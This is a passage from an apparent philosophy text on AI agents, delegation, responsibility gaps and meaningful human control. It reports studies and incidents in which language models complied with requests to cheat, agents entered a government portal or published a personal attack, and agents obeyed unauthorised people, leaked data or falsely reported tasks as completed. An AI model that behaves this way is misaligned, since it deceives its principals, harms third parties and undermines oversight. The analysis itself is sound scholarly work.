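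The gap is easy to exaggerate, because someone who directs an AI agent closely can still earn praise for the result. Film directors earn praise in the same way, by choosing, rejecting and fitting together what others make. The programmers in Anthropic's count made most of the planning decisions, so they could fairly take credit for a good plan. If all the research leader did was type "write me a winning application", she deserves little credit for the application.

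When a film's costumes are beautiful, though, the credit that the director cannot claim goes to the designer who made them. When an AI agent writes an elegant paragraph, its developers and the many people whose writing trained the model may deserve some credit, but none of them wrote the paragraph, so some of the praise goes to nobody. This does much less damage than a harm that nobody answers for, because the reader still has the paragraph. It matters more to people who used to write such paragraphs well than it does to the reader.

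### What delegation does to the delegator

A person who regularly hands over such tasks may also become worse at them. Shannon Vallor applies this worry to morality in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), using a term for what happens to workers when machines take over a skilled trade. Her argument, in outline, is:

1. Acting well takes moral skill, which includes noticing what a situation calls for and finding a fitting response.
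2. People acquire and keep this skill only through practice in real situations.
3. When they hand situations of some kind to a machine, they stop practising on them.
4. So they tend to lose the skill for such situations, or never acquire it.

The first premise is Aristotle's, and it is plausible to anyone who has seen a tactless person follow good advice. The second also goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things, and it has some support from outside ethics. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in about 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop,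 and spotting a growth isn't a moral skill. But the study suggests that even experts can lose an ability they stop exercising.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what a person hands over. If the research leader lets her agent book rooms, she gives up almost no moral practice. If the agent turns down every student who asks for help, she loses practice at refusing people without humiliating them. She may still practise that face to face in her office, and some of the skill probably carries over. A new lecturer whose agent has written all his refusals since his first week is at greater risk, because he may never acquire the skill.

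Defenders of delegation reply that it frees attention for what matters. Someone who saves an hour on scheduling can spend it with a struggling student, and few people learn much about kindness from scheduling. Vallor allows that technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them. The reply is sound if people do spend the hour that way, but many will spend it on more delegation, as OpenAI's researchers seem to when they run four agents at once. People also learn things from doing chores themselves. A student who asks for the third time to postpone a meeting may be in trouble, and someone who reads the requests is more likely to notice.

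### Rolling dice for money

Losing a skill takes time, but delegation may also change how people behave straight away, by making it easier to do something they know is wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a standard task. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported the numbers, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

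In the first study, 597 Americans were randomly assigned to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 percent of them were honest. The other three groups had to let a simple program report for them, and each instructed it differently. One wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows three, report six", and about 75 percent of them asked for honest reports. Another picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program on, and about half chose the honest set. The last group turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

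A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they could instruct the program, and their honesty closely matched that in the first study. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who writes "if three, report six" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the program. In Ludwig's terms, the second person intentionally made money and could avoid formulating any particular false report, though she could hardly claim that the false reports had nothing to do with her.

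The third study is closer to ordinary use because its participants gave instructions in everyday language, as people mostly do with today's AI agents. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. By their own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, much as with the written rules, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. But the machines complied more often. When asked to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied in 79 percent of cases, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98 percent. About half of the human agents refused, although refusing cost them money.

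A fourth study replaced the dice with income that participants had earned and had to declare, with a 35 percent tax going to the Red Cross. This time, people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 83 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85 percent. Across the dice and tax tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, and machines roughly 60 to 95 percent. Warnings reduced the machines' compliance. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness had much less effect on most of the models.

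Random assignment makes it likely that the way of giving instructions caused the differences in the first study, but it is less clear that the moral discomfort of lying explains them. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the observed 15 percent. Participants probably didn't choose at random, but part of the drop in honesty from 75 to 15 percent may have occurred because the dial made it easier to be counted as dishonest. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

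Nor can the experiments establish what regular delegation does to a person, because each participant took part in a short session for small change. They involved no colleagues and nobody whom a participant would have to face the next day. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and none of them worked through a long task with tools of its own. In both the third and the fourth study, 74 percent of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future, which fits badly with the picture of people eager to let machines do their lying. (Most of those who had cheated said the same.)

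The results do weaken one defence of delegation. A human secretary may refuse an unethical order, and knowing this may restrain the person giving it. But if a research leader asks her AI agent to tell a student, falsely, that a reference went out last week, the agent may send the message before she has second thoughts.

### Tasks that lose their point

An AI agent can make a task pointless by doing it, even if the agent is perfectly honest and its user keeps all her skills. Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) divides human activity into labour, work and action, which helps to identify the tasks at risk. Labour, such as cooking and cleaning, meets the recurring needs of life and has to start again as soon as it is done. Work makes lasting things, such as tables, buildings and books. Action is what people do and say among one another, and through it they show who they are.

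Most email handling is labour in this sense. People lose nothing when a machine sorts their spam, just as clothes come out of a washing machine as clean as they would from a tub. Arendt still feared that automation would free people from labour after they had forgotten any higher activity worth being free for. With work, the product keeps its value whoever or whatever made it. A program that runs well is useful even if an agent wrote it, but the maker's achievement is lost, and this loss is the gap that Danaher and Nyholm describe.

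Action loses the most when it is delegated. Arendt thought that a deed loses its meaning without a "who" attached to it, whereas a work of art stays relevant even when nobody knows the artist's name. She was thinking mainly of politics, where citizens speak and act in public, but the point also applies to apologies, promises and condolences. The collaborator's letter was well written, and having no author didn't make it a worse piece of writing, but it failed as an act of sympathy because nobody was sympathising.

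Many tasks fall under more than one of Arendt's headings. When a research leader writes a reference for a student, looking up dates and formatting the page is labour, and an AI agent can do it. Writing a good paragraph is work, and the agent can help with that too. But the committee wants to know what the research leader thinks of the student, and if she hasn't thought about the student, the agent has no opinion of hers to pass on.

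## The argument that nobody is responsible

When nobody is responsible for a libel, its victim has a real grievance and nobody to take it to. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, a programmer who had turned to philosophy, argued that machines that learn would make such cases common, and he called the problem the responsibility gap. According to The Irish Times (2023), John Danaher describes the paper as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but whether Matthias was right has since become one of the most discussed questions in the ethics of AI.

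### The lift that learned

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines, where responsibility lies with whoever has control. The manual describes what a machine will do if the operator uses it properly, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something the manual doesn't provide for, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

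Suppose that a lift in an office tower learns from experience where people will be waiting. It leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, at great cost to her company. The manufacturer points out that the lift had changed its own settings since it went into service, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The lift wasn't badly built either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias adds that statistics don't settle who is responsible for the delay, even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best.

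The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. For some of the things that learning machines do, neither their makers nor their operators have enough control or foresight.
3. The machines themselves are not responsible.
4. Someone ought to be responsible for these things.
5. So there are outcomes for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody is.

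Matthias spends most of the paper explaining how makers lose control of their machines. A programmer who writes every line of a program can look up what it will do. With a neural network, she can only test the finished system and infer what it has learned. If the system keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. An agent that moves about the internet or a building acts "outside the observation horizon of its creator", who may hear of a fault only much later. He thinks people will not give up such machines because they need them for tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis.

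Matthias says far less about why someone ought to be responsible, and mostly appeals to a shared sense of justice. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because the law can make people pay even when they had no control. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility, but even if they work, they leave the moral question open.

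### War crimes and the wish to punish

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. In its example, an uncrewed aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and in any case he thinks they are no more responsible for what it does than parents are for children who have left home. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the machine because it cannot suffer.

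Unlike Matthias, Sparrow gives a reason for thinking that someone ought to be responsible. He holds that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. In his view, an army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that war will always bring some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he condemns weapons that make this the normal result. He therefore concludes that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines. Sparrow grants that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects combat to become too fast for such a rule, and a pilot who fires at whatever an AI marks as hostile is already relying on the AI's decision.

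Sparrow's reason for excusing the officer also differs from Matthias's for excusing the lift's manufacturer, since it does not depend on unpredictability. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Sending a child to kill a particular person may be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child makes choices that the commander does not control. The comparison seems to weaken his argument, because most people would blame a commander who armed a child, especially since the child can't bear the blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies that AI must create a gap, makes the same point using an officer and a child soldier.

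Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Many philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it. Danaher thinks this retribution gap is much harder to close than the gaps others had discussed, because a law can order an insurer to pay for a broken leg but can't make the insurer deserve punishment. One danger is that people will punish a scapegoat instead.

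### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of several gaps, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the culpability gap. It occurs when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. Suppose a clinic's AI agent postpones a patient's appointment by three weeks to fill an empty slot in the calendar, and an infection spreads in the meantime. The clinic had tried the agent for months, its supplier had tested it on thousands of calendars, and neither had any reason to expect this.

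A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other. A student asks the research leader why she turned down his request for a meeting, and she can't tell him, because her secretary agent did it and she doesn't know why. His question need not be an accusation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see such everyday questions as part of how people understand themselves and one another.

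A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot give citizens the explanations they owe them. For example, a town council might use a private company's AI agent to select benefit claims for investigation. If residents of one street ask at a public meeting why so many of them have received letters, the councillors can only refer them to the company.

The active responsibility gap arises before any harm does, when people who design or use AI are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who told the agent to answer comments without asking first, seems to have given little thought to what the volunteers dealing with it might have to put up with.

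Few of these problems come from learning machines alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also blame organisations, laws and habits, and later work on other technologies supports this view. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that responsibility gaps arise where interface design, organisational routines and the law meet. An operator may remain formally responsible for a swarm after losing any practical chance to interrupt it.

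Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that the four belong together. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute and how much we strongly feel someone should bear. On this definition, the council could learn to explain its letters well and still leave open who is to blame for them. Da Silva is right that the remedies differ. The operator's case also suggests that an active responsibility gap can exist without a culpability gap, because a person who neglects a duty of care is usually to blame. But the longer list is useful to someone who has suffered harm, because she may still be able to get an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

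### Running a risk knowingly

Critics of Matthias most often attack the claim that makers and operators lack the control that responsibility requires. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment and could not have known that a seizure was coming, but he knew that one might, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and got in. In the same way, the chapter argues, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows that it may hit a cyclist. Neither can predict when or where, but these kinds of accident are familiar, and every user should know about them.

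Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point about control. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he grants that the commander does not control the harm but insists that she controls the risk of it. Peter Königs goes further. Da Silva reports that Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because, in his view, harm from present-day AI comes from the recklessness or malice of developers and users.

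Sparrow anticipated this reply. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if one does. But Sparrow finds it odd to treat autonomous weapons the same way, because armies want them for their accuracy. This answer is weak. If the new weapon is more accurate, the officer takes a smaller risk, but he can still be responsible for it.

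A better answer is that people may run some risks without doing anything wrong. Every driver risks hitting a cyclist, but if a careful driver skids on ice that nobody could have seen, we don't blame him for having left the house. The driver with epilepsy deserves blame only if his risk was unreasonable, perhaps because his seizures were frequent and he could have taken the bus. Likewise, someone who deploys an AI agent for a good purpose, with sensible limits and after proper tests, may have run a reasonable risk. If the agent then does harm, nobody is to blame under this reply, so the gap remains.

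Even when the risk was unreasonable, the blame may be less than people expected, or of a different kind. An officer who sent out the aircraft without testing it is guilty of gross carelessness, but a conviction for carelessness would not match the belief of the dead soldiers' relatives that someone massacred prisoners. Defining a gap by amount, as Da Silva does, helps here because someone can be partly responsible while much of the responsibility that people expected to assign remains unassigned.

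The handbook chapter claims only that lack of control need not create a gap, and it concedes that there may be one when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. So the reply refutes the claim that nobody is ever responsible for what learning machines do, but Matthias needs only the claim that sometimes nobody is. He says in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter.

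### Accidents

Another objection is that sometimes nobody ought to be responsible, and Matthias's own example can be used to support it. He imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle across Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for this accident and that society bears the cost. He then imagines that the vehicle has a program that learns to judge terrain from pictures, and that it falls into a hole again, and he asks who is responsible. He does not explain why the answer should be different this time.

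Himmelreich distinguishes responsibility gaps from accidents. In Da Silva's summary, a gap exists only if something with at least minimal agency does an act that nobody is responsible for, but that a human would have been responsible for doing. A hurricane leaves no gap because it has no agency.

Several of Matthias's examples also fail this test. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places where no senior pathologist is available. It sometimes raises a false alarm because its designers preferred false alarms to missed cancers. A human pathologist who chose the same policy would not be to blame for a false alarm, even though it would distress the patient. Nor would a human lift attendant be to blame for a sensible but wrong guess about where people were waiting. But a pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal, and a programmer who wrote the attack on Scott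 Shambaugh out of wounded pride would deserve blame for it. Sparrow's case therefore supports the gap better than these examples, which Matthias used to introduce it.

Critics reply that a responsibility gap may do little harm even if it is real. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* suggests that two possible purposes of holding people responsible could be met in other ways. A programmer could prevent a recurrence by repairing the system, without anyone being punished, and a funeral could affirm the victim's dignity. But these substitutes are not fully adequate. Someone has to want to make the repair, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to care about safety. A funeral honours people who die of old age as much as those who die in a massacre, so it cannot express that someone wronged the dead.

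Steven Kraaijeveld answers Danaher in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) with a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that leaves little reason to trust it. He applies it to the intuition that someone must deserve punishment. If he is right, people who find no culprit should question that intuition rather than blame the machine. This would resolve the retribution gap, but the relatives Sparrow describes would still have a reasonable wish to know why the soldiers died, even if their wish for revenge is unreasonable.

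Calling something an accident also affects who pays. The public can reasonably share the loss of a Mars vehicle sent up for everyone's benefit, but it is less reasonable to ask it to share the losses from a commercial AI agent while a company keeps the profits. According to The Irish Times, Matthias now thinks that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. So the claim that someone ought to be responsible is doubtful if it means that someone must always be to blame, but much more plausible if it means that someone must always answer for what happened, even without having been at fault.

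### An old puzzle

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The inquiry found that the company had run the ship very sloppily, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive a penalty that seemed to match the disaster. Da Silva recounts that the philosopher Philip Pettit used the case, which involved no learning machine, to argue that responsibility can go missing in a company. A similar problem arises in Christian List's puzzle about directors' votes, where separate votes can commit a firm to a pay cut that every committee member opposed. Each member can then tell the employees that he was against it.

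Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations created the culpability gap long before learning machines existed. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap with AI always comes down to either the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a whole.

The puzzle is old but may still be unsolved, and there is reason to think that AI adds something to it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* differs from Pettit on the ferry disaster, arguing that several people were responsible and that the difficulty is working out how much each of them was. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes. This explanation doesn't apply if an AI agent causes harm even though everyone involved took proper care.

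The usual remedy for companies does not carry over easily to AI agents either. Pettit thinks the only way to guard against a responsibility gap is to hold the company itself responsible. An AI agent has no directors or shareholders, so the remedy has to apply to a company or person behind it. In the research leader's case, that person is the leader herself, and the original question was whether she is responsible.

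Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute to an even older one. Before P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, philosophers generally assumed that capacities such as control make a person responsible, and that others may hold her responsible because she is. On Oimann and Tollon's reading, Strawson reversed this order, so that our practices of holding each other responsible determine who is responsible. Among the seven authors they reviewed, those who believed in a responsibility gap, including Sparrow, all assumed the older order, while those who put practice first, such as Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, saw no gap.

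If practices settle who is responsible, a society could close a responsibility gap by holding operators responsible consistently enough. But practices can be mistaken, as the trial of the sow at Falaise was. Oimann and Tollon explain that philosophers who put practice first therefore usually require that blame be fitting. We then have to ask whether blame is fitting for an operator who took every reasonable precaution, which is the question Matthias raised. The two theories disagree about what makes someone responsible, but under a sensible version of either, we still have to decide his cases one by one.

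### Gaps that people might want

Danaher has since argued that some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), which Da Silva summarises, he considers choices in which even the right decision does serious harm, such as which of two patients gets the one intensive care bed. People can pretend that the choice is not tragic, make it and bear the burden, or delegate it, possibly to a machine, even when the machine cannot be responsible and it would be wrong to hold anyone else responsible in its place.

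Danaher thinks delegating a tragic choice to a machine is sometimes the best response. A machine feels no anguish, so letting it choose between two patients could spare a doctor years of distress. People may also avoid a necessary decision if they expect to suffer for making it. In other cases, he thinks the other two responses are better.

The proposal is good where it relieves people of a burden that helps nobody. But a doctor who makes the right choice between two patients does not deserve blame, so delegation cannot relieve her of it. Delegation spares her anguish and a meeting with the family of the patient who did not get the bed. The family may well need that meeting. They would find little comfort in hearing that nobody decided against their relative, especially since somebody decided how the machine should rank patients.

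People whose choices are merely selfish can get the same relief, such as the participants in the die-roll experiments who turned the dial towards profit. A manager who finds it unpleasant to dismiss staff before Christmas may sincerely regard the choice as tragic. Danaher needs a way to distinguish such cases from the hospital's, and the people who would benefit from a responsibility gap are not well placed to judge.

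### What AI agents change

Matthias already included "autonomous agents" among the machines he discussed, but he meant search-engine programs, robot vacuum cleaners and electronic pets. Today's AI agents strengthen some parts of his argument and weaken others.

He denied that makers can foresee what happens mainly because machines keep learning while in use. Most AI agents now learn little during use beyond keeping notes in files. They are also easier to inspect in one respect than the networks he described, because logs can record which tools an agent used.

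The surprises now come more from the sub-goals that agents adopt. Matthias's lift could do little more harm than waiting on the wrong floor. He also imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and knocks over a child, but galloping is still a way of moving. An AI agent asked for health statistics may get into a government portal, and one assigned to fix bugs may publish an attack on a volunteer's character. Nobody chose these sub-goals or could have listed them all in advance.

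This makes the particular act harder to foresee, but the risk-taking reply requires only that people foresee the kind of act. A developer who has heard of the Medicare case is like the driver who knows about his epilepsy. Each incident that becomes public makes it harder for developers, and for companies that deploy agents professionally, to claim that they could not have known.

Laypeople are in a different position. Someone who installs an agent to sort his bills has no manual in Matthias's sense, because nobody can give him a complete account of what the agent will do. He is like a driver whose doctor never told him about his epilepsy. He may read at the bottom of the screen that AI can make mistakes, but he cannot learn from this that the agent may write to his landlord and dispute the rent. The claim that operators lack foresight is therefore stronger for him than for the owner of a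 lift. But if the developer knew of the danger and failed to explain it, responsibility shifts from the user to the developer. A gap remains only if the warning was clear, the user took it seriously, and both had good reason to accept the remaining risk.

When an agent works through the night, neither its user nor its creator is watching, and by morning it may be too late to correct anything. But the user decided to let it run overnight, chose which accounts it could use, and could usually have instructed it to pause before sending anything. She has less control over each step because of her own choices, and she can be blamed for those choices if they were careless.

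So AI agents make it harder, on the whole, to maintain that neither makers nor operators could be responsible, even though many individual users have a better excuse than before. They also strengthen the claim that someone ought to be responsible. The executive on the 34th floor was angry, but the lift had only delayed her. Agents now more often do things that resemble wrongs, such as libel, trespass or breaking a promise, and people reasonably expect to find a wrongdoer. They may find someone who did something less serious. If MJ Rathbun wrote its attack without direction, as Shambaugh thinks most likely, its operator is to blame for carelessness, but nobody felt the spite that the post expressed.

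## Meaningful human control

If a lack of human control leaves no one responsible for what a machine does, one remedy is to build and use machines so that someone keeps enough control. Meaningful human control is the kind of control that makes it fair to hold a human responsible for what a system does. It is hard to say what this consists of when no one is operating the machine directly.

### The fire button

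The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, introduced it in 2013, and diplomats soon took it up at United Nations talks in Geneva. In a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two claims that few people would dispute. The first is that no machine should be allowed to use force without any human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding the situation, doesn't control the attack in any sense that matters.

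This explains why people added the word "meaningful", but not what it means. Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that lawyers still disagree about it. The most influential philosophical answer is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory of human responsibility, which rests on their concept of guidance control.

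In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Sally turns right during a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have steered the car right anyway. She couldn't have made it go anywhere else, but she is responsible for the turn because she still guided it. For a person to have this guidance control, the process that leads to the act must respond to reasons. It must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and some kinds of manipulation.

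Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions on a system, tracking and tracing. They use "system" broadly. Kozlovski explains that for a self-driving car, the system includes the people on board, the other traffic, and the law.

### Tracking and tracing

A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. The idea follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used conditionals of this form to define knowledge. For a reason R that favours some behaviour B, it amounts to two conditionals:

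- If R held, the system would do B.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do B (unless it had some other reason to).

Suppose a manuscript is unpublished, so the secretary agent has a reason not to send it to outsiders. An agent that never forwards anything satisfies the first conditional but not the second, because it would also hold back a published article. It therefore doesn't track confidentiality, even though it never discloses confidential material.

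Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. According to Kozlovski, a self-driving car would have to identify those reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result. For example, a passenger may want to get home in time for a football match, but not if that means taking sharp turns at high speed. She may also habitually ignore a particular stop sign, but the car should still stop there.

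Tracing requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, give the standard example of a drunk driver. As with Hart's drunken captain, we can trace the harm to earlier decisions, here the driver's decisions to drink and then to drive.

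A company cannot meet this condition just by naming someone as responsible. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver at the wheel. Kozlovski argues that declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The person needs training for the role, and the car must allow her to act on her responsibility.

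Someone who presses "approve" can fail both conditions. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the educational charity DG Humana, gives a hypothetical but plausible example. A housing office clerk oversees a tool that ranks applicants. Each morning she gets two hundred names, each with a one-line reason, and she may move any of them. She has forty minutes, or twelve seconds a name.

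Suppose one applicant's daughter has started using a wheelchair and the tool has no field for that. The tool would give the same ranking if she didn't use one, and the clerk, who sees only the one line, would approve it either way. So the tool and the clerk together fail to track a reason that matters. We also can't trace the ranking to the clerk, because she doesn't know how the tool produces it and has no time to find out. The manager who bought the tool and set the clerk's hours may satisfy the tracing condition, but the clerk's approval doesn't help to satisfy it.

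The reverse is also possible. Wood's thermostat responds to his reason for setting it, and he understands what it does, even though he doesn't look at it again all day.

### Fourteen good refusals

In a 2020 paper on self-driving cars, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by their distance from the act. For example, a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, and she wants to leave it so that she can get home and be rested for work. Her intention to take the exit is a proximal reason, because it is close in time to the turn and concerns little else. Her plans for the evening and her career, her values, and the duties of her job are distal reasons. A car can respond faultlessly to proximal reasons when it brakes and merges, and still fail to respond to her plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

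An AI agent can go wrong in this way over hundreds of small steps. Baum and colleagues imagine that the secretary agent has a sensible reason each time it declines a meeting, but most of the people it turns down are students. The invented numbers below show how that could happen in a week.

The research leader keeps ten half-hour slots a week for meetings. Collaborators and journalists plan ahead, and by Sunday evening collaborators have booked six slots and journalists two. On Monday at eight, another collaborator books the ninth, and at nine a student books the last. Nine more students write during the week, mostly on the day they get stuck. The agent truthfully tells each of them that the week is full and offers the following week, which is filling up in the same way.

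| Who asked | Requests | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Journalists | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Students | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 14 |

None of the fourteen refusals was a mistake, since the agent had no slots left. But nine were to people the research leader has a duty to supervise, and if this goes on for a term, some of them will hardly see her. The agent tracked the requests and free slots but not the duties of her role, so it would have filled her calendar the same way if she had no duty to supervise anyone.

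Asking her to approve each refusal would probably not have helped, because with a full calendar in front of her she would have approved all fourteen. A report on Friday might have revealed the pattern, but only if it sorted the requests by sender, and by then the students had gone a week without help.

### Oversight before the act

Baum and colleagues conclude that the principal has to do much of her overseeing before the agent acts. They start from Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising an automated process, in which people plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. Since the research leader can't monitor every step, she has to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

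The principal does this through what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, a written statement of the conditions under which the agent works for her. It has four kinds of content. Purposes define what the agent should pursue and what takes priority, for instance that supervision comes before publicity. Authorisation boundaries define what it may do. For example, it may decline meetings but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group. Considerations are the values and duties it should weigh when no rule decides the case, such as bearing in mind that students tend to ask late because they are stuck. Escalation triggers define when it must stop and consult her, perhaps before it refuses the same student a second time. She still intervenes in single cases, but on terms she chose in advance.

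She doesn't have to invent all of this, because much of it comes from her roles. Her university has rules on confidentiality, and anyone who supervises students owes them some time. But roles can also conflict, as when a student needs her urgently on the day her funder expects a report. She then has to decide for herself what to do and include that decision in the agenda.

Most entries also have exceptions. The agent may turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, but not one from an old collaborator who now also writes for a newspaper. Nobody can list all such exceptions beforehand, so Baum and colleagues want the agenda to record reasons and not just rules.

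For the same reason, the agenda is never finished. The research leader regularly reviews what the agent did, looking for patterns across many messages, and revises the agenda. She may discover a commitment she had never written down, as she would from the nine refused students, or find that the agent had to choose between two considerations she hadn't ranked. The students may also object to something she considered fine. After the invented week, she might keep three slots free for students until the evening before. Her calendar would then depend on whether she had students, as tracking requires. If the slots stay empty throughout the exam period, she can revise the agenda again.

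To support this, the software must be able to take in reasons with their exceptions, keep records that a busy person can read, and apply each revision before the next round of work without being retrained.

### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures and assign each to the principal or the provider (the AI Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market). The examples here apply their scheme to the research leader.

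| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits or misstates something the role requires | She never mentions supervision | The principal |
| Translation | The system cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can use | She ranks students above journalists, but the software keeps only "decline when full" | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent departs from the agenda while working | It forwards a manuscript in spite of the ban | The provider |
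| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | She leaves the log unopened for a month | The principal, or the provider if no human could read the log |

It will often be hard to tell a specification failure from a translation failure. Suppose a user writes "be generous to students" and her agent sends them long, warm refusals. She will say the agent misread her, and the provider will say she was vague. They could try clearer wording and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, but each has an interest in the result.

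Compliance failures already happen. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues (2026), who tried to make live agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, some disclosed sensitive information, and some reported that they had completed a task when they had not. False reports are especially damaging because a principal who inspects an agent's work may have little other evidence. Baum and colleagues conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on requirements that present systems can't meet, people should wait to deploy it until systems can meet them.

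(Harm may also occur when nobody has failed. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must still answer for it, though without blame.)

Baum and colleagues designed the scheme for one person who supervises one or more agents, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution as principal. This is a large restriction, because most agents that decide about loans, benefits or jobs act for institutions.

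### Whose reasons count

The secretary agent should track the research leader's reasons, which can mean what philosophers call her motivating reasons or her normative reasons. A motivating reason is a consideration that actually moves someone. Suppose the research leader finds one of her students tiresome and would be glad never to see him again. An agent that learned to keep him away would track that motivating reason perfectly. A normative reason counts in favour of an act whether or not it moves anyone. If the student's thesis is in trouble, for example, that is a normative reason for her to see him.

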